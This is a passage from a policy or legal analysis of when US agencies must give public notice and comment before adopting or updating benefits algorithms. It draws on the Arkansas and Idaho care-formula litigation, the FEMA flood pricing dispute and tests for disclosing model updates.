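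Talbert proposes that software may need notice and comment if it meets three conditions: officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests; it limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them; and it shapes the record that courts review. Courts have not adopted this test. The third condition helps identify changes that judges would otherwise miss, but it seems too strict as a general requirement. The Labor Department's unemployment formula needed notice because it affected funding, regardless of what a later record might have contained.

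The larger uncertainty is how far a recommendation binds staff, which nobody can tell from the code. Suppose two offices use identical software that recommends "approve" or "refuse". In the first, staff have forty minutes for each case and depart from the recommendation 15 per cent of the time. In the second, they have four minutes, must justify every departure in writing, and depart in one case out of 500. The second office has a much stronger reason to treat the software as a binding rule. Managers could make either office work like the other by changing a workload target.

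An agency has to decide whether to give notice before it launches a system, but the best evidence of how far staff will follow the system comes afterwards. After 2017, ICE officers could still override their tool to release people, yet releases fell by half. A lawyer could only have guessed beforehand whether the tool would bind officers.

Engstrom and Ho suggest looking at whether reviewers have enough time and independence to disagree, and at where the agency has set the threshold for sending cases to a person. They oppose requiring notice and comment for every algorithmic tool and prefer a check in which staff decide a random sample of cases by hand. But they think the choice of threshold is well suited to public comment, since it trades one kind of mistake against another.

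### The exemption for grants and benefits

Even a plainly legislative rule is exempt from the Act's notice-and-comment procedure if it concerns public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. This leaves a very large gap for welfare software. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that a method for distributing benefits would ordinarily be exempt. Maryland won only because the Labor Department had promised in its regulations not to rely on the exemption.

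In 1970 the federal health department made a similar promise, usually called the Richardson waiver after Elliot Richardson, the secretary who issued it. The promise, published in the Federal Register in February 1971, was to use notice and comment for grants and benefits despite the exemption, and to use the good cause exception only sparingly. Courts came to treat it as binding. In 1982 the department, by then called Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed a regulation that would have made the policy easier to depart from and harder to enforce in court, but never adopted it.

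HHS's *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) withdrew the waiver on 3 March 2025, with immediate effect. The department gave cost, efficiency and flexibility as reasons. It also argued that the waiver contradicted the text of the Act, and cited *Perez* for the principle that courts may not impose procedural requirements beyond the Act's maximum.

The practical reasons are real, since an average rule takes more than 460 days to pass through notice and comment, according to research that Ben Zur cites. The legal argument is weaker because that principle limits courts but leaves agencies free to choose extra procedures. The congressional committees behind the 1946 Act expressly said that the exemptions should not discourage agencies from using notice and comment voluntarily. HHS itself still lets its offices use it for grants and benefits when they wish.

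In August 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025) that the withdrawal of the waiver was itself a rule. HHS had to send it to Congress before it could take effect, and had not done so. HHS had called the withdrawal a procedural matter that did not substantially affect outsiders. GAO answered that people had lost a right to notice and comment that they could enforce in court. GAO decisions of this kind do not strike down rules, so the finding did not restore the waiver.

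Samuel Bagenstos, a former general counsel of HHS, told CBS News that ending the waiver would let the department "move a lot faster" on big policy changes. With the waiver ended, HHS can often change the numbers in a benefits formula and publish them only when they take effect, unless another law forbids it.

HHS has still lost at least one preliminary ruling since then. In July 2025 it issued a directive, effective immediately, that restricted Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor families, by immigration status. HHS expected hundreds of thousands of children to lose access. It argued that it had only interpreted an existing law, but a federal judge in Seattle rejected that argument in September, Courthouse News reported. The judge found that the department had probably broken the law by skipping notice and comment, and blocked the directive while the case continued.

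The withdrawal does not apply to the Social Security Administration, which has been independent of the health department since 1995. Its own statute makes the commissioner's regulations subject to the Act's rulemaking procedures. Those procedures arguably include the benefits exemption, but the agency generally uses notice and comment anyway.

### When another statute requires notice

Congress can require notice for a programme that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts. In 1987 it did this for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, after deciding that the health department's voluntary policy was not enough. Under the Medicare statute, a change to a "substantive legal standard" on benefits, payment or eligibility requires a regulation and at least 60 days for comments.

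The Supreme Court applied this in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), a case about how Medicare calculates extra payments to hospitals that treat many poor patients. One part of the calculation divides the days of care for Medicare patients who also receive a federal income supplement by the days of care for all Medicare patients. In 2014 the department posted a spreadsheet of these fractions online and noted that it had included patients in Medicare's private plans, who tend to be better off.

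Suppose a hospital provided 1,000 days of care to patients in traditional Medicare, including 200 days to people on the income supplement. Its fraction is 20 per cent. If it also provided 500 days to patients in private plans, including 50 days to people on the supplement, counting those days lowers the fraction to 250 out of 1,500, or about 17 per cent, and the hospital may receive less. The government estimated that a total of $3 billion to $4 billion was at stake over nine years.

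The department argued that it had only interpreted the statute. The Court held by seven votes to one that this was no defence, because the Medicare statute does not contain the Act's general exemption for interpretive rules. The Court left open exactly what counts as a substantive standard. Still, *Allina* is probably the most useful precedent for someone challenging a Medicare formula, since the department had put its policy in little more than a spreadsheet and a note. The end of the Richardson waiver does not affect the decision.

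Grant programmes can have their own notice-and-comment requirements. A federal court has ruled that the housing department changed the terms of its homelessness funding without the notice and comment that the funding statute required.

### The dispute over flood insurance prices

The states' suit over federal flood insurance raises several of these questions, and no court has yet decided them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) insures about 4.5 million properties. In October 2021 it began pricing policies with a new method, Risk Rating 2.0, which uses catastrophe models and more information about each property. Starting in April 2022, it extended the method to existing policies as they came up for renewal.

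FEMA announced the project in March 2019 and published details in April 2021, but it did not use notice and comment. Ten states and a group of Louisiana local bodies sued in June 2023. The Louisiana Attorney General's complaints include the lack of notice and comment and FEMA's alleged failure to consider the protection that levees provide.

In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), the Justice Department argued that the method is not a legislative rule, because policyholders still pay premiums and get the same cover, and the statute had always required FEMA to base rates on actuarial risk. FEMA expected 97 per cent of policyholders to pay less or at most $20 a month more. This defence is not very convincing on its own, because the unemployment formula in *Batterton* also left the programme in place and changed only the amounts.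 Some Louisiana households also face increases of thousands of dollars.

The argument from the statute's wording is better. Until 2012, the statute required FEMA to set the rates people pay "by regulation". Congress then removed those words and required only notice of the rates from time to time. The Justice Department reads this as a decision that rates do not need rulemaking. The states' best answer may be that Congress removed a specific duty but did not expressly remove the general one, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires a later statute to do that expressly.

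As a fallback, the government argues that any mistake was harmless because the states had years of information and meetings with FEMA and have not identified a comment they were unable to make. If that argument succeeds, it would help agencies that announce software changes openly without following the formal steps, but it would do little for an agency that changed its software without telling anyone.

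In March 2024 the judge let the ten states and three parishes pursue most of their claims but refused to suspend the new prices, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Louisiana v. Mayorkas*. He did not say who was likely to win. The Trump administration has continued its predecessor's defence. In late July 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss the case, and both sides were due to file briefs in November, according to Frank (2026) in *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs*.

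### The good cause exception

An agency can also skip notice and comment for good cause, if the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts generally interpret these grounds narrowly. The first covers real emergencies, the second covers minor or technical changes that would not interest the public, and the third covers cases where advance notice would itself cause harm.

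Each ground for skipping notice and comment could plausibly apply to software. An agency should not wait 60 days to repair an update that has started to cut off eligible people by mistake. Correcting a mistyped postcode in a table is unlikely to interest anyone. A benefits agency that announced a new fraud check in detail might teach fraudsters how to pass it. A budget deadline that an agency set for itself is a much weaker excuse, and it is probably the one the home care department would have.

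To use the good cause exception, the agency must publish its finding, with brief reasons, in the rule, so the exception removes the comment period but does not let the agency change policy unannounced. A department that changed its cut-off without telling anyone could hardly claim good cause afterwards, because it never made the finding.

On 9 April 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, that told agencies to make greater use of the good cause exception. They were to repeal regulations that were unlawful under ten listed Supreme Court decisions, without notice and comment where the exception allowed. The stated reasons were that keeping an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when the law leaves no choice.

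This argument is persuasive if a court has already struck down the same regulation, but much less so if only the agency has decided that its regulation is unlawful. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument from the federal energy regulator, because accepting it would have let any agency avoid notice and comment by declaring its own rule defective. The memorandum cannot change the statute or bind the courts. It also concerns repeals of written regulations, so it does not give agencies general permission to change software without public notice. However, an agency that repeals a rule this way may then reprogram the system that applied it.

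### A decision sequence for an agency

An agency's staff could work through the following steps before they change a system, and keep the answers on file.

1. Describe the change in a sentence or two. If it will affect how the agency treats a class of future cases, assume that it is a rule, even if only the code will change.
2. Compare the change with the statute and regulations. If it corrects software that contradicts them, make the correction and tell the people affected. If it picks a number or condition that the text does not supply, it is probably legislative.
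3. Ask whether staff can depart from the result in practice, and whether the change alters what people receive, owe or must submit to. If the case for skipping notice rests on human review, record how much time reviewers have and how often they disagree with the current system. Check again a few months after launch.
4. Check whether the subject is a grant, benefit, loan or contract, and whether the agency has waived that exemption. A waiver can disappear overnight, so look for the current version.
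5. Read the programme's own statute. It may require a regulation or a comment period even if the Administrative Procedure Act does not.
6. If the agency needs notice and comment, publish the proposal. If it has good cause to skip this, publish the finding and the reasons with the change.
7. Allow at least 30 days between publishing the final rule and switching on the new version, unless an exception applies, such as the one for rules that relieve a restriction. For a "major" rule, generally one with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more, the wait is 60 days, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Is the Agency Following the APA?*
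8. If the answers point in different directions, consider using the procedure anyway. The D.C. Circuit observed in *Batterton* that this avoids litigation where the duty is open to debate, and it costs less to do before the launch than after a judge has ordered it.

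## Arkansas and Idaho: courts that enforced notice on care formulas

In May 2018 an Arkansas judge barred the state's Department of Human Services from using a formula to set home-care hours because the department had not properly announced the formula. By then nurses and software had been applying it for more than two years, and the department had no approved method to replace it. Idaho's courts also stopped cuts from a care formula, but on different legal grounds and with a remedy that kept the system running.

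### From nurses to tiers

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and older people on low incomes with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. For about seventeen years, a state nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. According to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people on the programme, nurses asked about 30 questions until 2013 and more than 280 after that, but still chose the hours themselves.

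On 1 January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged two care programmes into one, called ARChoices. Nurses still asked the assessment questions, but they no longer decided how many hours of care each person received. Software called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) used the answers to place each person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of weekly hours, from six to 81. Nurses could not move anyone to a different tier. According to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, federal Medicaid officials had approved the merged programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

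Few people could qualify for the top tiers, which required something like a breathing machine or intravenous feeding. According to Legal Aid figures in *Judge*, a May 2018 newspaper report by Davis, one person had 81 hours in November 2016, 158 had 46, and everyone else who had been assessed had 37 or fewer. Under the old programmes, nurses could award up to 56 hours to younger disabled people and about 48 to older people.

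Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Peggy Sanders, who has heart failure and kidney disease, went from 48 to 21. They and five others sued, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average. Another plaintiff, Louella Jones, testified that after her hours fell from 40 to 19, she went without food because she could not prepare meals, and had to stay in soiled clothing.

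The seven were not typical, since Legal Aid's own figures for people assessed by May 2016 show that 47 per cent lost hours, 43 per cent gained some and the rest saw no change. The plaintiffs argued that the people with the greatest needs had lost the most. Both groups might have had something useful to tell the department in 2015 about whether to move hours from the people with the greatest needs to others.

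### What the department announced

According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the department issued a 242-page packet in August 2015 containing a notice of rulemaking and the text of the rule. In the notice, the department announced that it was merging the two programmes and raising the personal care rate from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour, and it invited comments until 1 September. RUGs appeared in the rule and policy manual but not in the notice.

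On 1 December the department wrote to tell everyone on the programme that its name was changing and that "you will continue to receive the same services". Two weeks later officials asked a legislative subcommittee to approve the rule, again without mentioning RUGs or the new way of setting hours.

Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice. The notice must include either the "terms or substance" of what the agency intends to do or a description of the subjects and issues. A rule is invalid unless the agency has substantially complied.

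The plaintiffs sued on 26 January 2017, more than a year after the formula took effect. On 7 February, Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs or reducing their hours under RUGs. The department appealed, arguing among other things that it had substantially complied and that the plaintiffs had known about the rule.

The state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order on 9 November 2017. It had to decide whether Griffen had reasonably found that the plaintiffs would suffer harm that money could not repair, and that they would probably win. On the first point, the court relied on Jones's testimony and the other plaintiffs' sworn statements. On the second, it relied on the "same services" letter, the silence at the subcommittee hearing, and the notice's failure to mention RUGs, which a division director had admitted in court.

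The department also wanted the plaintiffs to go through its internal appeals first. The court excused them, partly because it agreed that an appeal would be futile, as it was for the woman who scored 60 in the invented programme.

*Ledgerwood* is therefore useful to challengers, but the ruling is narrow. The court upheld a temporary order protecting seven people, so the department could keep using the formula for everyone else in a programme of about 8,800. The court expressly avoided ruling on the merits, and it did not separately discuss whether knowing about a rule from another source could cure a defective notice.

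### The emergency rule and the contempt finding

In his final ruling on 14 May 2018, Griffen found that the department had not told the public about the specific nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in the state until it had "properly promulgated" a rule.

Three days later the department took an emergency rule containing the same formula to a committee of legislators, who approved it. Arkansas law allows an emergency rule without notice or comment, for up to 120 days, if the agency finds an imminent peril to public health, safety or welfare, or needs to comply with federal law. The department argued that Griffen had created the emergency by leaving it no way to assess new applicants or reassess existing ones.

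Griffen suspended the emergency rule on 21 May. Two days later, after a four-hour hearing, he held the department in contempt and called the rule "a manufactured emergency", Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. At the hearing, the official who had signed the justification testified that she knew of no facts showing an imminent peril. Another official was not aware that anyone had asked the federal government whether the state could use a different method.

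In April 2019, the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019). It based its decision on the wording of Griffen's order. A court can hold someone in contempt only for disobeying an express command, and Griffen had required a "properly promulgated" rule without specifying public comments. The emergency procedure was one lawful way to promulgate a rule, and the department had followed its steps. The majority held that Griffen's disagreement with the department's reasons was no basis for contempt.

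Chief Justice Kemp, dissenting, thought the real question was whether the department should have used the emergency procedure at all to readopt a formula a judge had just forbidden. He seems right about the purpose of the May order, but the majority's reading of its text is hard to fault, so a judge who wants the public to comment before an agency readopts a formula should write that into the order.

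A week earlier, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court had dismissed the department's appeal against the permanent ban, because a new rule was in force and Griffen had lifted the ban. The justices declined to define "substantial compliance". The court has therefore never finally ruled, in this litigation, that the 2015 notice was invalid.

### The people who waited

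The department stopped assessing people after the May rulings. By 11 June 2018, it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people overdue for annual reassessment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. When Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October, almost five months after imposing it, the backlog had grown to almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue reassessments, the newspaper reported.

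The applicants probably suffered most. ARChoices is for people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home, and applicants had no earlier allocation to fall back on. For people already in the program, an overdue reassessment hurts those whose condition has worsened but may protect those whose hours the formula would have cut.

Legal Aid argued that the department could have let nurses decide again. But on 12 June George Failla, of the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote that the agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve a method based on professional discretion. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, objected that Failla was answering a short and slanted letter from the state, and that federal regulations did not require an algorithm. Even so, the email supported the department's claim that it had no usable alternative, for which Griffen had found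 no evidence three weeks earlier. If state officials had asked the agency before the hearing, or better still in 2015, the judge could have shaped his order around the answer.

The department also caused some of the delay itself. It had planned a hearing on a permanent rule for 12 June and expected the rule to take effect in September. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* reported that the department dropped this plan after the contempt hearing, citing Griffen's statements there. The department then asked him whether it could start again. The rule took effect on 1 October, so the interruption probably added only weeks. Most of the delay came from having to run a full rulemaking while the programme was on hold.

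### What the comments changed

This time the department took written comments and held five public hearings around the state. People on the programme complained so strongly that the House and Senate public health committees recommended against the rule. Miller, a legislator whose own hours had fallen under the formula, did not want to hold up other people's services but told colleagues that the RUGs method "sucks", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

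A rules subcommittee backed the rule anyway. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* quotes one lawmaker, Hammer, telling the audience that RUGs was "not the system we want" because of their "intense pressure". The formula stayed in the October rule, but the comments led legislators to oppose it on the record. Nobody had done so in 2015, when officials sought approval without describing the formula.

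The formula then lasted only three more months. The Arkansas Secretary of State's *Arkansas Administrative Rules* shows that the department proposed new "Task and Hour Standards" on 5 October 2018 and made them final on 21 December. The department must have been drafting them while the old formula was still going through approval, so the comments cannot be the only reason for the change, but they may have made it harder for the department to keep RUGs.

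Under the replacement, in use since January 2019, an assessor estimates how many minutes of help a person needs with each task. In a simplified example, 45 minutes a day for bathing and dressing and an hour for meals would add up to 105 minutes a day, or a little over 12 hours a week. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *In-home care changes OK'd by lawmakers* reported that a department official expected this to be more flexible than the tiers. Anyone who disagrees with the result can at least dispute the minutes for a particular task.

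But the package of changes also brought annual caps on each person's in-home help. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals* records a complaint that the nursing home association, whose members compete with home care, had been involved in the proposals when others had not. By April 2019 Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people whom the department had removed from the programme after the new assessment found their needs too great or too small. UAMS's *ARChoices Update Optum Assessments and More* (2019) reports that legislative committees discussed continuing problems with the assessment tool three times between July and October 2019, and that the department's reports to legislators contained little of substance about the quality of the assessments.

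The Arkansas Department of Human Services seems to have continued changing its practices before seeking public comment. In a later legal notice, it invited comments on adding its ARChoices assessment process to a manual, and acknowledged that staff were already using the process.

### Idaho's unexplained budgets

In Idaho the dispute was about individual notice. The state's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities gives each person an annual budget for services they choose. An assessor records the person's needs, and software called the budget tool uses them to calculate the budget. It starts from a constant and adds or subtracts an amount for each characteristic. For one plaintiff in 2011–12, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

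The health department changed the tool in July 2011. The Ninth Circuit's *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) describes how the department altered the weights, stopped counting the need for help with mobility, and cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. Living situation now added money back, so the lower constant did not cut everyone's budget by $30,000. Many budgets still fell that autumn, and the letters said only that, based on an assessment and a file review, "your individual budget is calculated to be" a certain sum. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the state also called its formula a trade secret.

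Twelve people sued in January 2012, and a federal judge restored their earlier budgets within weeks. He later extended the protection to everyone in the programme. The department argued that it had taken nothing away by calculating lower budgets, because it had not yet refused anyone a service. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in June 2015. It held that the letters were inadequate because they did not explain why the budgets had gone down.

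The legal basis was the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes away a benefit, along with Medicaid's own hearing rules. An Idaho-style claim therefore does not depend on whether a formula counts as a rule, which is the main issue in federal notice-and-comment cases. Its weakness is that it protects people only through the individual letters they receive. By 2016 the department was on its third draft of the letter, which had boxes for changes in a person's answers and one marked "other". If the department reweighted the formula while a person's answers stayed the same, the assessor would have to explain the change under "other" and would need to know enough about the software to do so.

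#### What the judge found inside the tool

After the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the data behind the tool, the case moved from the letters to the formula. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described in unusual detail how badly the state had built that formula.

The department began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had incomplete payment totals or identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original 3,512. The department argued that 733 was still a statistically significant sample. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were also unknown ones, and noted that one region was under-represented.

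The department's staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10 to 15 per cent of participants. Before the department abolished human review, staff raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, though people with weak cases presumably requested reviews less often. The department had never checked how many budgets were insufficient, and it had not recalculated the tool each year as it knew it should. A manager testified that the department had always intended to test the tool but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

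Winmill held that the tool violated the Constitution because it was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, a problem that better letters would not have fixed. He ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on improving the tool and to test it regularly.

### Stopping the cuts without stopping the care

The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) called for a new model to replace the budget tool, with a target of 24 months and regular comments from participants and guardians during development. Until then, the department could keep using the old tool, but each person would receive their highest budget since July 2011 unless the tool produced a higher one. The earlier court order had restored about $30 million a year in assistance.

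That was expensive, and it meant that a tool a judge had found unreliable stayed in use for at least two more years. New applicants had no earlier budget to protect them from the tool's errors. But the department could still admit and assess people, which Arkansas could not do in the summer of 2018.

Griffen might have avoided much of the backlog with a similar order that barred cuts to anyone's existing hours and gave new applicants provisional hours under the formula until the department had taken comments. Applicants would have received care under a defective rule, and some would have received too little. But for a person who cannot get out of bed alone, 32 hours a week is still much better than waiting for care.

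An agency can prepare for this before it launches a formula. Arkansas's earlier programmes expired when the new one began, so there was no approved method to return to. An agency in Arkansas's position could ask its federal funder in advance to approve a temporary fallback. It could also keep the data needed to restore people's previous hours. It should name the formula in the notice, because the 2017 ruling offers little support for disclosing it only in the other 241 pages.

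## Deciding which updates need notice

Arkansas gave notice of a new payment rate for care but not of the formula that would set how many hours of care people received. To avoid that mistake, an agency needs to decide in advance which changes it will announce.

Important changes can be hard to find if an agency announces every update, though that is the simplest rule. If the invented home care department published a notice whenever staff updated a software library, a nurses' association might have to read hundreds of notices to find the one about the cut-off. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that disclosing every update overloads users, while disclosing none leaves them relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect. It also rejects halting updates, since models go out of date. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims,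 which may handle long COVID badly. He warns that requiring the full procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze agencies' use of AI.

Requiring notice only for new systems would be less work, but it would miss some of the worst cases. ICE had used its risk tool for years before it removed the option to recommend release, and Idaho cut people's care budgets by changing a tool it already had. Such a rule would also encourage agencies to adapt old systems to new purposes.

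### A worked example

Suppose the home care department also uses a machine-learning model to choose which of its 50,000 recipients must prove again that they qualify. Anyone the model flags has 30 days to send in medical and financial papers, and loses home care if they miss the deadline. The department retrains the model on newer cases. The old version flags 2,000 people and the new one 2,500, but only 600 are on both lists.

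The update flags a net 500 more people, raising the share of recipients flagged from 4 per cent to 5 per cent. It flags 1,900 people whom the old version did not (a different group from the 1,900 who scored 60) and clears 1,400 whom the old version flagged. In total, it changes the result for 3,300 people, or 6.6 per cent of recipients.

This share is called predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) shows how little overall accuracy reveals about it. If one model is right 90 per cent of the time and its replacement 91 per cent, the replacement might correct 1 per cent of cases and leave the rest unchanged. But it could also correct all of the old model's errors and make new ones in another 9 per cent of cases, which would change 19 per cent of results. The department's totals are just as uninformative, because they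 would fit 500 changed results if everyone on the old list were also on the new one, or 4,500 if the lists had nobody in common. Staff can find the true figure only by comparing the two versions' results for each person.

High churn means that many people will get a different result although nothing in their lives has changed. The update may still be a good one, since the old model may have flagged many of the 1,400 for no good reason.

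#### What the average hides

One county has 5,000 of the recipients, a tenth of the total. Flags there rise from 200 to 600, or from 4 to 12 per cent of recipients. In the rest of the state they rise from 1,800 to 1,900, or from 4 to 4.2 per cent. The county therefore accounts for four-fifths of the net increase. If flags elsewhere had fallen by 400 instead, the statewide total would not have changed, but the county's rate would still have tripled.

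That increase also affects shared services. The same few doctors would have to write letters for 600 people within 30 days, and the same legal aid office would get the calls.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe a similar problem in a hypothetical hospital system that advises on stroke patients. Its developer retrains it after a scanner upgrade, and overall accuracy improves slightly. But the system now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases change more often. Doctors who had learned when to trust the old version are now relying on outdated experience. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short on-screen message warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ.

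A large change in a small subgroup's flag rate may be chance. In a village with 40 recipients, for example, the rate triples if the number of flags rises from one to three. An agency that checks a hundred small groups will almost certainly find a few large jumps, so a subgroup test should require a minimum number of people as well as a change in the rate.

### Comparing the tests

A test based on **what was altered** is the easiest to apply, because engineers know what they changed before they run anything. Abraham and Bucknall propose that commercial AI providers log any change to parts such as the system's instructions, filters or data sources. Caputo counts a move to a different type of model as one sign of a material change. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effects. Replacing a whole database program may not alter any results, even though changing a single digit, such as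 60 to 61, can.

Ferrario and Hatherley explain that under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes, or if a change that the original assessment did not foresee affects compliance with the Act's requirements. They consider this test too coarse for deciding what to tell users, because many permitted updates still change how people should rely on the system. The retrained model keeps its purpose and might well need no new assessment.

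Tests based on how outcomes shift are closer to what people care about. Caputo would look at approval rates, effects on different populations and which factors drive the results. A change in those factors matters even when the totals stay the same. If a disability model starts to give more weight to medical evidence than to work history, applicants need to know which papers to send. The drawback is that someone has to choose the thresholds.

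**Whether people can act on the news** is more useful for deciding how early to give notice than whether to give it. Recipients who hear about the retrained model can start collecting their papers. But requiring notice only when people can act would excuse silence towards those with the fewest options. Someone with a score of 60 cannot raise it, but she can still arrange other care or object to the new cut-off.

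Finally, an agency can ask **whether a human option disappears**. This test would have identified the ICE change without statistics or a percentage to argue about. It must include staff instructions, because Australia's health department limited the aged care override by instruction and left the button in place.

The table applies these tests to both invented changes, with thresholds chosen only for illustration.

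| Test | Retrained model | Cut-off moved from 60 to 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Any component changes | Yes | Yes |
| New purpose or type of model | No | No |
| Overall rate moves by 2 points | No (1 point) | Yes (3.8 points) |
| Results change for 5% of people | Yes (6.6%) | No (3.8%) |
| A county's rate doubles | Yes (4% to 12%) | Unknown without county figures |
| People can act on the news | Yes | Partly |
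| Staff lose an option | No | No |

The cut-off change is the more serious of the two, since losing care is worse than having to send in papers, yet it falls below the 5 per cent line. Thresholds should therefore be lower where the consequences are worse.

### Talbert's conditions and a change of threshold

Talbert would consider notice and comment for software only if it meets three conditions: its use is mandatory, it limits lawful reasoning, and it is integrated into the official record. He exempts threshold adjustments that neither change the available reasoning nor materially affect the distribution of outcomes.

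The home care scoring software meets the condition on mandatory use. It probably also meets the condition on the record, because the score is what a hearing officer sees. Taken alone, the move from 60 to 61 seems to fail the condition on reasoning, because it does not close off any argument. Nurses already had no way to argue that a person below the line had a substantial need.

However, the conditions make more sense as a way to sort systems than individual changes. The regulation refers only to "substantial need", so any fixed cut-off rules out reasoning that the regulation allows. The software as a whole therefore qualifies. Talbert recommends that agencies evaluate a change to such a system under notice-and-comment requirements if it substantially alters the available reasoning or significantly affects outcomes. Ending help for 1,900 people surely counts as significant, but a threshold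 change that affected a dozen people would be exempt.

The retrained model probably falls outside Talbert's test. It selects people for checks, but staff still decide what the papers prove, and the flag may never appear in the record of a later refusal. Yet the model changes the result for 3,300 people, some of whom will lose help because they miss a deadline. Talbert's conditions are useful for identifying hidden limits on officials, but an agency would also need an outcome test.

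### Hard cases

#### Small updates that add up

An agency could make a large change through a series of updates, each too small to trigger notice. Ferrario and Hatherley address this by comparing every update with the version first deployed instead of the one just before it. They describe each version by a set of measurements, and one simple way to measure the change is to add up the absolute differences between the current and original measurements.

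Suppose the department tracks the percentage of people flagged statewide and in the county, and both start at 4. The first update moves them to 4.1 and 4.6, the second to 4.3 and 5.3, and the third to 4.4 and 6.0. No single update adds more than 0.9 to the total difference. But the total difference between the start and the third update is 0.4 plus 2.0, or 2.4, which would trigger disclosure if the threshold were 2.

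This method needs two additions. The agency should also count how many individual results change, because two versions can have identical rates and flag entirely different people. After announcing a version, the agency should use it as the new baseline, or every later update might trigger another notice.

Providers may also try to game any fixed threshold. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for the standard test cases while the system's behaviour changes in other cases. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones, but accept that this would not eliminate the problem. A benefits agency can make gaming harder by running the old and new versions on its whole caseload.

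#### Bug fixes

A fix that restores the announced policy does not need public comment, because the public has already seen that policy. The fix may still need notice. If a fault has led the agency to overpay people for two years, they will have planned around the money, and the agency should tell them before it corrects the payments.

The greater danger is that an agency will describe a new policy as a fix. Australian officials called the limit on overrides a clarification. A reasonable safeguard is to require staff to cite the published text that the old result contradicted. Staff could not do that for the change from 60 to 61, because the regulation contains no number.

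#### Pilots

If a new version runs in the background and staff never see its results, a log entry is enough. A pilot that decides real cases is a policy change for the people in it, so they need notice before it starts. Comments will often be more useful after the pilot, when there are results to discuss, but the agency should collect them before it extends the system to everyone. The agency should also set an end date and a maximum number of participants, since a pilot with neither could become permanent without anyone proposing it.

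#### Vendor updates

An update affects people the same way whether the agency or its supplier chose it, so the same tests should apply. Asking the vendor for a fixed version helps only until that version is retired. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the AI company Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Changing hosts can also affect outputs, because Microsoft's service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service for the same models lacks.

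An agency should negotiate with its vendor to run the old and new versions of a system side by side for long enough to test the new one and give notice. It also needs written permission to test, since some vendors' terms restrict benchmarking. If a vendor forces an urgent switch for security reasons, the agency can announce the change the same day and publish its comparison of the two versions afterwards.

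#### Continuous retraining

A model that retrains itself every night has no obvious release date. Often the agency can keep each version fixed for a month or a quarter and compare it with the last one it announced. It should run both on the same files, because otherwise it cannot tell a change in the model from a change in the applicants. If the agency has a good reason to update the model more often, it could seek advance approval for a range of changes.

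### Approving changes in advance: the medical device model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already distinguishes between changes to medical devices that need a new application and changes that don't. It traditionally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. In 2022 Congress allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its application and then make them without applying again.

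FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts:

- a description of a limited number of specific changes, including how often they will happen and whether software will make them automatically
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set beforehand
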